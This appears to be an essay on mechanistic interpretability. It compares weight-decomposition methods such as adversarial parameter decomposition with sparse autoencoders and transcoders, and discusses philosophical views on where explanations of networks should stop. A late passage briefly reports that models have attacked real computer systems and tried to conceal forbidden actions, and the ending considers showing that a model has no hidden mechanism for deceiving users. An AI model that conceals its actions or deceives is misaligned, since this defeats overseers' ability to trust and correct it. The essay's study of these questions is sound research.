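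To choose among the many ways of splitting the weights, Braun and colleagues used minimum description length, the principle that the best description of some data is the shortest. They wanted components that add up to the original weights, are needed only a few at a time, and are each as simple as possible. They thought such components could justifiably be called the network's underlying mechanisms.

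APD recovered the known components of three small artificial networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. But each component was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of computation. It also estimated each component's importance from gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) described SPD, a method that needs less computation because it uses smaller pieces, and that tests their importance by removing random amounts of them. Bushnaq and colleagues then developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also searches for the most damaging removals, and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

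### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

VPD divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. A subcomponent has a read direction V and a write direction U. It measures how much of V an activation contains and writes that amount of U. If V is (1, 0) and U is (0, 2), for example, the activation (3, 5) contains 3 units of V, so the subcomponent writes (0, 6). A full matrix W is the sum

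W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues provided 38,912 subcomponents for 24 matrices.

Training pushes the pieces towards four properties:

- They add up to the original weights. Δ guarantees this, and a penalty keeps Δ small.
- As few as possible are important for any one input.
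- The important ones are enough to produce the output, whichever of the others are present.
- Each piece is simple.

A second network estimates the importance g of every subcomponent at every position in a text, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs all of it). The training procedure then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, it can be off, on or anywhere in between. The model's predictions should stay the same for every choice of r.

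Nobody can test every choice of values for r, so VPD tests random choices and choices that an optimiser adjusts step by step to do as much damage as it can. Bushnaq and colleagues added the optimised choices because decompositions trained only on random ones failed under the worst choices.

Going by its published dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. A network that large could do much of the language model's work itself by picking a set of pieces tailored to each input. The third property is meant to prevent this by requiring the language model to give the same answer when unpicked pieces are put back.

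### Why the pieces should not split

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately absurd decomposition. Each text in the training data gets its own component, which makes the network give the right output for that text and is marked as important only there. A final component, never marked as important, makes the components add up to the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every output and needs only one component per text, but it is a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the network works. It also grows with every new text, like an SAE that keeps splitting its latents.

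The lookup table passes the test if researchers switch off every unimportant component at once. It fails if they leave some of those components on, because components invented for other texts then interfere with the output.

The same thing happens in two dimensions. Suppose a matrix leaves every two-number activation unchanged, and someone proposes four pieces for it, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Each piece has length 1 and reads and writes along its own direction. For the input (1, 0), only the first piece is marked as important.

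- With the first piece alone, the output is (1, 0), which is correct.
- The piece at 45 degrees would add (0.5, 0.5). Leaving it half on gives (1.25, 0.25).
- With all four pieces on, the output is (2, 0). The pieces add up to twice the original matrix, so Δ has to be the original matrix with its sign reversed. Leaving only Δ and the first piece on gives (0, 0).

Training penalises all these errors. Halving the four pieces makes them add up correctly, but the input then needs three of them, because the first supplies only (0.5, 0) and the pieces at 45 and 135 degrees have to supply the rest. If the matrix is split into two pieces, at 0 and 90 degrees, this input needs only one and no input needs more than two. An SAE has no comparable safeguard, because a latent that is off contributes nothing and can't spoil a reconstruction.

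The argument limits the number of pieces but not their directions, since pieces at 45 and 135 degrees would work equally well if the activations vary freely. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) describe a small artificial network that squeezes five features into two dimensions and then passes them through a matrix of this kind. The decomposition contains two subcomponents for that matrix, both always active. They call the values of such individual pieces "meaningless" because only their sum matters.

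In that network, a single matrix handles five features with two pieces. An SAE trained on the same activations would ideally learn five latents, one per feature. The two counts are compatible because a network can represent features separately and still process them all the same way at some step. If the weights have a lowest level of parts, it could therefore be coarser than the list of features.

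### The capacity test

If VPD avoids splitting in practice, giving it more subcomponents should not increase the number it uses. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it with half, one, two and four times the original number, or about 19,500 to 156,000. They counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once in a million tokens. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, with about the same accuracy and sparsity.

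They also trained transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, and the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. To see whether the new latents were split versions of old ones, the researchers compared write directions and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller single-layer transcoders, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger ones, while only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

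This is the best evidence so far that a search for a network's parts can stop by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every other model they decomposed, including small artificial ones whose true parts they knew. By contrast, the SAEs in earlier experiments kept using additional latents, up to the largest dictionaries anyone tried.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* showed something like splitting when the penalty on importance was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of it to a flaw that let the method multiply a subcomponent by a negative number, and the splitting largely disappeared when they fixed the flaw.

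However, the figure of 6,500 to 7,000 depends on the definition of a live subcomponent. The rest of the paper analyses the run at the original capacity and reports 9,972 live subcomponents, counting every subcomponent whose average importance was above one in a million. The paper says that a sharp gap usually separates live subcomponents from dead ones, but the choice of definition evidently still changes the count by about 3,000.

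The test also varied only the capacity. The researchers have to tune two penalties, which control how many subcomponents are important at once and how often each is used. They advise others that too weak a penalty on frequent use tends to give fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated functions. The number of live subcomponents may therefore depend on the penalties even if it doesn't change with capacity.

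### How much the pieces leave out

A set of parts should also be complete. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept all the subcomponents and left out only Δ, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.72. When they kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, an average of 205 at each position, the error was 2.94. The original model had the same error after about 12% of its training, so the subcomponents marked as important account for the basics of what it learned but miss many of the refinements.

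Damaging combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces are a more serious problem. The table shows how far the predictions shifted as the optimiser took more steps to find such combinations.

| Steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, switching off the six neurons behind "an" in Llama-3.1-8B shifted its predictions by about 5. A divergence of 40 means the predictions are unrelated to the original ones. The splitting argument assumes that unimportant pieces can be present in any combination, which is only roughly true for this decomposition.

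Requiring perfect robustness may be too strict, though. Suppose a network has 100 circuits that are idle on some input, but because of superposition each still adds noise of either +0.01 or −0.01. With all 100 present, the noise mostly cancels. If an optimiser removes the 50 with negative noise, the other 50 add up to 0.5, which could change the output. Most people would still call those circuits idle, but a test that allows every combination of removals would reject a decomposition that seems sensible.

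Bushnaq and colleagues made the optimiser use the same combination for a whole batch, 128 texts in this test, to keep it from exploiting noise in a particular text. The collapse at 320 steps is therefore hard to explain by noise alone. They think much greater robustness is achievable, and suggest better ways of searching for damaging combinations during training.

They have no fully satisfying answer to how much would be enough. They propose asking which combinations someone would realistically remove when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs. If the decomposition works in those cases, failures elsewhere may not matter. The standard for a good decomposition then depends partly on its use, even though the test is a test of the network.

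### Do repeated runs agree?

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds. For each piece in one run, they found the most similar piece in another and averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders, training some in the usual way to reproduce each layer's output and others, like VPD, to reproduce the model's final predictions.

| What they compared | Average similarity between seeds |
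|---|---|
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD subcomponents (both directions together) | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents after grouping | 0.32 |
| Single-layer transcoders, final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, final predictions | 0.35 |
| Single-layer transcoders, layer outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, layer outputs | 0.61 |

VPD does much better than chance, since the corresponding figure for whole subcomponents before training is 0.01. But different runs clearly don't find the same pieces, even when they find a similar number of them. The transcoders with the best agreement are of the kind that split most freely, although these had small dictionaries, which tend to agree more. No method in the comparison has been shown to pass both tests.

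Vigouroux and Sharkey list several reasons runs may differ. Training may stop short of the best solution. The pieces may drift from the original weights in ways that cancel out, as when the two matrices that decide where attention goes both rotate by the same amount. If a part of the network needs several subcomponents, their individual directions are arbitrary, as in the plane.

If the last explanation is the main one, grouping the subcomponents should improve agreement considerably. Grouping them raised agreement only from 0.28 to 0.32, but the researchers had not tuned the grouping carefully, so this is weak evidence against the explanation.

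Bushnaq and colleagues consider it possible that no single decomposition is the right one. Networks may learn well partly because many different settings of the weights work, and there could likewise be many equally good decompositions. They care more about whether the pieces are faithful to the network's computation than about getting the same pieces every time.

Redundancy is one way such a space could arise. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number, and repeatedly disabled one or other of its two attention layers during training, so that each learned to do the job alone. With both layers intact, only one is needed. A method designed to mark as few pieces as possible is therefore pushed to mark the pieces in one layer and ignore the other, though the task favours neither layer. When they decomposed the network, the result did miss many of the attention subcomponents,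 and no measure of output accuracy would reveal the omission.

### Tests on other models

Researchers have also tried decomposing only the weights that matter for a few chosen inputs. Christensen and Riggs (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to a two-layer transformer and to individual prompts in GPT-2. They warn that when a decomposition covers only a small part of a model, training can add new computation to the unused components. The resulting circuit may be misleading because it is smaller than the model's own.

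Vigouroux and Sharkey, who is also one of VPD's developers, tried to prevent this by training on ordinary text at the same time. Their method puts everything that the chosen inputs don't use into a single undivided remainder. In a 12-layer transformer, they decomposed the weights that the model uses to complete two common lines of Python, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They then took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model now completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions for most other text hardly changed. They tried only these two pairs.

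The swap is good evidence that the pieces perform identifiable functions in the network. They were not trained for it, and there would be no reason to expect a piece that merely correlated with the right answer to work when rewired.

In the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents for the two prompts, while the same prompts activate 1,708 in the decomposition of the whole model. The main reason appears to be that the targeted method merges subcomponents into larger pieces. If two subcomponents of one matrix always read the same amounts, say 2 and 3, their combined output is always 2U₁ + 3U₂, which a single subcomponent can produce. With only two short prompts to explain, many subcomponents never vary independently. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore advise researchers to choose inputs that divide the weights as finely as they want.

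A tree and a sidewalk that always appear together pose the same problem for an SAE. Decomposing the whole model on its full training data is less arbitrary than picking two prompts, but some things in that data also never vary independently, and different data could separate them.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on larger models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models. To measure how coherent the pieces were, they showed a language model four texts that activated a piece and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They also removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the damage was confined to that feature, compared with removing random pieces.

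| Model | Odd one out, VPD | Odd one out, ASPD | Precision of removal, VPD | Precision of removal, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 times random | 3.1 times random |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 times random | 2.7 times random |
| Qwen 3 8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 times random | 6.7 times random |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were no easier to interpret than expected by chance. Bushnaq and colleagues had found that ignoring very small importance values made their own subcomponents much more coherent. Cao and colleagues tried this too, but the scores for the larger models stayed near chance.

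The comparison may still be unfair to VPD. Its developers say that each new model requires careful tuning of several settings, and a rival team has less reason to tune them well. Decomposing one matrix at a time is also a different task from decomposing a whole model. The results raise doubts about how well VPD works at scale, but they don't directly test the splitting argument, because Cao and colleagues used a single capacity for each matrix.

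ASPD gets its better scores partly by giving up what made VPD relevant to whether there is a lowest level. It pairs each piece of the weights with a sparse latent for the activations, and switches the piece on only when that latent is active. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. The number of pieces equals the number of latents, which the researcher chooses, and nothing in the method stops a piece from splitting when more latents are added. In GPT-2, Cao and colleagues hoped to find a piece specific to words that follow "John" but found one for words that follow a name, and suggested that a finer decomposition might be needed.

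### What sets the size of a piece

VPD's capacity test suggests that the weights can be divided into smaller pieces only up to a point. How much that limit reflects GPT-style networks rather than the method depends on what counts as one piece.

VPD's pieces have rank one by design, partly to save memory. A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind by rank, but it can still have parts. Suppose one piece reads "cat" and writes "animal", and another reads "dog" and writes "animal". Their sum reads "cat plus dog" and writes "animal", so it also has rank one. If cats and dogs never occur together, the combined piece is needed exactly when one of the two would be, so counting important pieces gives no reason to separate them.

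Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated jobs, and added a penalty that grows slightly faster than a piece's frequency of use. If a piece is fully important at s positions in a batch, the penalty is proportional to

s log₂(1 + s).

One piece for both animals, used 8 times, has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Two pieces, one for each animal and each used 4 times, have a total penalty of 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6, so training pushes toward two pieces.

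This penalty always favours further division, but the rule about leaving pieces on limits it. The "cat" piece can divide into one for Siamese cats and one for other cats only if each reads almost nothing when the other is needed, and that depends on how the network represents cats. So the stopping point depends on the network's structure, but also on the strength of the penalty and how much interference training tolerates. The researchers chose the form of the penalty largely by trial and error, though they also justify it by arguing that pieces the network uses more often have to be specified more precisely, which takes more bits.

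Some parts are too large for one subcomponent, because they have a higher rank or extend over several matrices. VPD finds these by grouping subcomponents after training, again by looking for the shortest description. Each time the network uses a group, the description has to name it, which takes log₂ k bits if there are k groups, and has to include its contents, which cost α for each subcomponent. For two equally common subcomponents, merging shortens the description if

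α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ k) / 2,

where c is the share of one's uses in which the other is also important. With 10,000 groups and α set to 1, two subcomponents merge if they are used together more than about 13% of the time. With α at 10 the threshold is 60%, and with α at 100 it is 94%. The theory does not supply a value for α. It expresses how much the researcher cares about keeping the description of a single input short, compared with reusing the same groups across many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely grouped subcomponents in their own analyses, since most were easy enough to interpret individually.

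The groups also depend on the measure used to decide whether two subcomponents belong together. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner changed only this measure. Grouping subcomponents that are important at the same time recovered known mechanisms better than grouping them by how they affect the output, although Mayner had predicted that the output-based measure would work best.

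These choices depend on what "simple" means. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and VPD describes a network in terms of rank-one matrices. It measures how many of them the network uses on an input and how often, but not how their outputs interact inside a neuron's activation function. Two subcomponents that each look simple might still interact there in a complicated way. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they want a short description of the whole computation, and that the length of the list of weights is only a stand-in for that. Nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is, and a better measure than VPD's could change where the boundaries between pieces fall.

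## Where explanations of networks stop, and whether purpose should decide

Researchers who decompose weights have to choose penalties and thresholds, which affect how large each part is. Machamer and colleagues read neurobiologists' explanations and worked out where they stop. We can do the same with four explanations of neural networks published between 2020 and 2026.

### Four explanations and their basic parts

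In 2020 and 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI explained how InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects curves. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026) treats this as a model case of mechanistic explanation. The researchers sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families and followed the weights from one family to the next. Neurons that detect stripes at a particular angle feed neurons for short lines, which feed neurons for longer lines and early curves, and these feed the curve detectors. They then built curve detectors in the same way by setting the weights of an empty network by hand, and the results closely resembled the ones InceptionV1 had learned.

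The basic part here is the neuron. It computes only a weighted sum and a ReLU, so nothing inside it needs further explanation, and each neuron in the circuit seemed to have one function. The hand-built copy is good evidence that the researchers explained the circuit in enough detail to answer their question.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They treated the attention head as the basic part. Each attention layer contains several heads, which move information between words. The researchers found 26 relevant heads out of 144 and sorted them into seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer later heads away from "John", and the last ones copy the remaining name. Heads suited this question because it was about moving names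 from place to place, and the researchers could switch heads off individually.

They did look inside some of the heads, and found that those that steer attention away from "John" pass on two signals: which name is repeated and where it first occurred. Heads may also be the wrong units for attention in general. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model, most of the pieces they found in its attention layers spanned several heads.

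In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic explained in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They used a transcoder to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each active latent influences other latents and the answer. Several latents concerned Texas, so they grouped them by hand into one unit. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" activates the Texas group, which combines with a group for naming capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas group's activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

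These researchers chose larger parts over the smaller ones available because the differences between Texas latents didn't matter to the question. They also took the model's attention patterns as given, since their method could not explain them. They reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The fourth explanation, from Bushnaq and colleagues, uses rank-one pieces of the weights as its basic parts. Given the text "< u , v", their model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. They found 158 pieces involved in this prediction. Removing the two that contribute most directly lowers the probability to 0.046, and the model predicts other closing marks instead, such as a round bracket. It still seems to encode that something is open, but no longer which kind of bracket it is.

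Bushnaq and colleagues rarely grouped these pieces and left the activation functions between them largely unexplained. Their graph records how strongly one piece influences another, but they regard the explanation as incomplete because nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

In the first three cases, researchers manipulated smaller parts than the ones they used to explain the behaviour. They examined single neurons, heads and latents, but explained the behaviour in terms of families of neurons, classes of heads and a Texas group. The smallest part they manipulated depended mainly on the architecture and their tools, while the grouping depended more on the question.

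### From neurons to features and partly back

Researchers stopped treating the neuron as the basic part of a network because some neurons responded to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained such cases by superposition. If that is right, a neuron is an accidental mixture of features, and researchers have to separate the features before they can study them. This was the main reason for training SAEs. As with Watson's holes in RNA, evidence about the system changed what researchers treated as basic.

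In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons from which later neurons would recover it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that the field misread this evidence. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and nobody seems to have published a second circuit of the same kind.

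Cammarata blames InceptionV1's confusing late layers on problems with its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When the network had later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

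This looks like feature splitting, which happens when a researcher chooses a larger dictionary, except that here the network itself was larger. Each network therefore has its own level of detail, which an observer can't adjust.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

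Part of the change comes from defining a single job differently. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. These jobs might seem unrelated to someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop and seen how each led to the next. Cammarata says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and how much weight weak activations get, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

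Shone and Dunlap (2026) give another example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about password-cracking software and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have nothing obvious in common, but the neuron adds "John" to both answers, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. When Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the output, they found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

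This neuron therefore has one job or two depending on whether we ask what activates it or what it does. Its effect on the output matters more for a mechanistic explanation, so the original anomaly may have come partly from studying neurons mainly through their inputs. But someone who wants to know why John came up in each case still has to distinguish the two.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls neurons "Atomic Units of Computation" in a heading, but it also sorts each neuron's activity into modes according to the smaller circuits that drive it. Most neurons have one mode, but one neuron that usually concerns Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Such a neuron is atomic in that the network computes a single number for it, although that number has more than one use.

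Researchers have not agreed on a new basic part. Shone and Dunlap note that most current tools still rely on learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words. Goodfire published the method for decomposing weights in April 2026 and the work by Tigges and colleagues in November, so even one company is pursuing two kinds of basic part.

Two of the best-known teams have meanwhile given less priority to listing all of a model's parts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems it could solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable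 components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction.

Lindsey's reasons are practical. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so what they do write may reveal less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

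This record supports the pragmatic claim about bottoming out, since researchers end their explanations at different parts of a network depending on their questions and tools. But they also disagree about the networks themselves, so the record doesn't show that interests explain everything about where they stop. Researchers gave up neurons as a stopping point because they thought they had found unrelated features inside them, and some are returning to neurons because they think that was a mistake.

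### One prediction at three stopping points

An example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows that explanations of the same behaviour can differ greatly in length. After "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of weight pieces that could produce this prediction with all the others switched off. They then repeated the search with a stricter test, in which an optimiser could leave the other pieces partly on in whatever combination most damaged the prediction.

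| Parts in the explanation | Probability of "her" using only these parts | With the rest changed at random | With the most damaging changes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| All the weights | 0.586 | – | – |

The six pieces form two pathways. In one, pieces in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries her gender to the next word. In the other, pieces in the third layer respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. This description is enough to explain how the model chooses a feminine pronoun. It is also enough to intervene successfully, since removing the piece that delivers the gender information makes "his" the most likely next word.

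The short explanation also suggests how the model handles a different sentence, "The prince lost". The researchers again found six sufficient pieces, but the ones that carry gender information were less specific to men than the earlier ones were to women. When they ran the princess sentence using only the prince's six pieces, the model predicted "his", so male pronouns may be its default.

The six pieces can't explain why the model doesn't predict something else. They give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, because they leave out the pathways that favour other words. When the optimiser turns some of those pathways back on, the probability of "her" falls almost to zero. The larger set includes much of what normally suppresses those pathways, so it is a better guide to what would happen if other parts of the model changed. Of its 150 pieces, 95 also appear at the same positions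 in the set of 160 for the sentence about the prince.

Even the 150 pieces do not explain why the model is only 59% confident. On their own they make the model certain, and the optimiser can still lower the probability to 0.443. The full calculation with all 67 million weights gives exactly 0.586 and would also give the exact effect of changing any of them. But it does not identify which weights matter, and nobody could learn how the model chooses pronouns by reading it.

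The first two explanations use parts of the same size, but the second includes more of them. Only the third uses smaller parts, single weights instead of rank-one pieces. Anyone explaining a network therefore has to decide how many parts to include as well as how finely to divide the network. Finding a lowest level would settle only how finely to divide it.

### The One True Decomposition

Williams and colleagues call the assumption that a network has one correct set of parts the "One True Decomposition". They favour explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models that cut across one another and serve different aims. They hold that no level of description is more mechanistic than another and that lower-level parts are no more real than higher-level ones.

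On this view, the best way to divide a network into parts may depend on whether the goal is to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention across these contexts. Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a dictionary size that suits the task is an example.

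Pluralism makes feature splitting less troubling, since a broad latent and several narrow ones may both be useful. But a latent labelled "starts with S" that misses the word "short" gives a false picture of what the network represents, whatever the explanation's purpose. Williams and colleagues think philosophy can help researchers tell real obstacles from artefacts of their explanatory schemes, and this kind of failure, called absorption, seems to be a real obstacle.

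Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024), who are also philosophers of mechanism writing about AI, take a similar view. Rabiza reports that they argue for studying complex AI systems as researchers study organisms, by investigating their functional organisation. They want a coordinated research strategy in place of isolated techniques. The parts to look for are robust, interpretable patterns that sustain the system's behaviour and serve the aims of the explanation. Interpretability and explanatory aims depend on people, unlike robustness and effects on behaviour, which depend on the network.

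Rabiza is more explicit about where explanation bottoms out. Mechanisms form finite hierarchies, and practical considerations and the interests of the people who need the explanation determine the lowest level of description. A developer who has to correct an error needs more detail than a member of the public who wants to know whether to trust a decision. Rabiza calls the size of an SAE's dictionary a "knob" that researchers can turn to see the model at a coarser or finer resolution.

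Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defend the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They think that a network that generalises to new inputs has learned internal structure, and that an explanation should match it. They call the ideal explanation in terms of this structure the "ur-explanation" and argue that each network has only one. An explanation can produce all the right outputs and still be unfaithful if it reaches them by different steps than the network does.

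Under one definition, an explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's own. This rules out many false explanations, but it doesn't determine how to divide those values into parts. For example, horizontal and vertical directions can predict an activation perfectly, and so can two diagonals. A trace of every operation in the network would also count as faithful, though nobody would accept it as an ideal explanation. The network may have real structure, but researchers need something besides this measure to decide what its parts are.

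People who search for a network's basic parts are also less committed to a unique answer than the term "basic parts" suggests. Bushnaq and colleagues write that components with all the properties they want would be strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in realistic networks.

### Does stopping by interest make explanations arbitrary?

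If interests decide where an explanation stops, any explanation may seem as good as any other for someone who likes it. This worry is a version of Franklin-Hall's complaint that reporting where scientists stop does not show why they are right to stop there. The princess example suggests a partial answer. People choose whether to ask how the model selects a feminine pronoun or what prevents it from predicting something else, but whether six pieces are enough to answer depends on the network. For the second question, they are not enough.

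But a poor test can make an inadequate explanation look good. In the example with angle brackets, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pieces through which the second layer's attention writes its output. In the full model, this reduced the probability of the right bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In the reduced set of 158 pieces, the same removal made almost no difference as long as everything outside the set stayed off. Someone who relied on the second test would conclude that the pieces were irrelevant.

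Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much circuit research has this weakness. Wang and colleagues' circuit of attention heads is some evidence for this. It reproduced 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name, but removing certain sets of heads, identified by a search for damaging removals, affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

Interests also can't decide between two conflicting explanations that answer the same question. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied how a network performs the same mathematical task and proposed mechanisms that each seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other. A pluralist can accept both a broad and a detailed explanation of the same network, but has no reason to accept two incompatible accounts of the same steps.

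Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers should choose between rivals by qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is that it should be hard to vary. They give each explanation E a score,

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change lowers the score. They propose this as a way to compare explanations, but it also works as a rule for when to stop adding detail.

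Suppose a coarse explanation is 50 bits long and gives the data a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability minus its length in bits, or −200 − 50 = −250. Dividing its parts once adds 30 bits and raises the probability to 2⁻¹⁶⁰, so the score improves to −240. Dividing them again adds another 30 bits but raises the probability only to 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The score falls to −260, so the explanation should stop after the first division.

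With ten times as much data of the same kind, the scores are −2,050, −1,680 and −1,610, so the second division is worthwhile. The rule is objective once someone has specified the data, but the stopping point still depends on how much behaviour people decide the explanation has to cover, and they can have good reasons for deciding differently.

The rule also depends on how one measures complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures: the number of entities, the length of the description and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that these measures can rank explanations differently, and that it is often unclear what counts as one entity. Counting entities therefore helps little when the dispute is about where one part ends and another begins.

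So explanations can still be criticized when people's interests decide where they stop, but two people can stop in different places without either being wrong. Someone who finds that unacceptable is asking for an explanation that is best for every question, and the princess example gives little reason to expect one.

### Do purposes select from levels that already exist?

Someone who believes networks have real structure can accept all this and say that our purposes only determine which of the network's existing levels we study. Biology often works this way. A physiologist and a biochemist study the same animal at different levels, but the boundaries of its cells don't depend on which level they choose.

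Some levels of a network are equally independent of the observer. The architecture fixes the layers, heads and neurons. Training determines how specific the neurons are, if Cammarata is right about the car neurons. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method eight times as many weight pieces, the number of live ones also stayed about the same, though it depended on other settings. Grouping can also reveal real units. Exchanging the Texas latents for California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the latents acted together as a unit that the architecture does not specify.

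Being able to vary the dictionary size does not by itself reveal levels in a network. A microscope's magnification also varies, but cells come into view at a certain magnification and keep their boundaries over a range of settings, as Simon's molecules do. If purposes select from existing levels, some latents should survive changes in dictionary size. Many of Peng and colleagues' latents did, but persistent latents do not by themselves make up a level.

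The number of parts to include is even less likely to come in levels. Bushnaq and colleagues say that parts affect the output to different degrees, so they do not divide neatly into important and unimportant ones. They suggest a future method with an adjustable cut-off, which would give anything from a short explanation with the most important parts to one that recovers the model's full performance. Unless there is a large gap somewhere in that range, no cut-off is more natural than the others, so the purpose of the explanation has to set it.

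Some purposes don't select any level of explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one piece of their model's weights to make the model complete text emoticons with a surprised face, a case they deliberately picked because it was easy for their method. They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that learns a small correction to the weights from examples. With 947 examples, LoRA made the same change with fewer side effects, and it required no account of what the piece did. Successful control is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation, and pluralists who value intervention also need their other criteria.

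The argument holds for some purposes and some parts of networks. It works best for deciding how finely to divide a network, where there are at least some boundaries to find. How much of the network to include seems mostly up to the explainer.

### When the purpose is to rule something out

If the purpose of an explanation is to show that a model contains no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users, a convenient stopping point doesn't seem to be enough. Finding such a mechanism would require identifying only a few parts, but showing that none exists requires some assurance that the search has covered everything. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire's work on neurons, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers originally hoped to discover harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it, including in future models.

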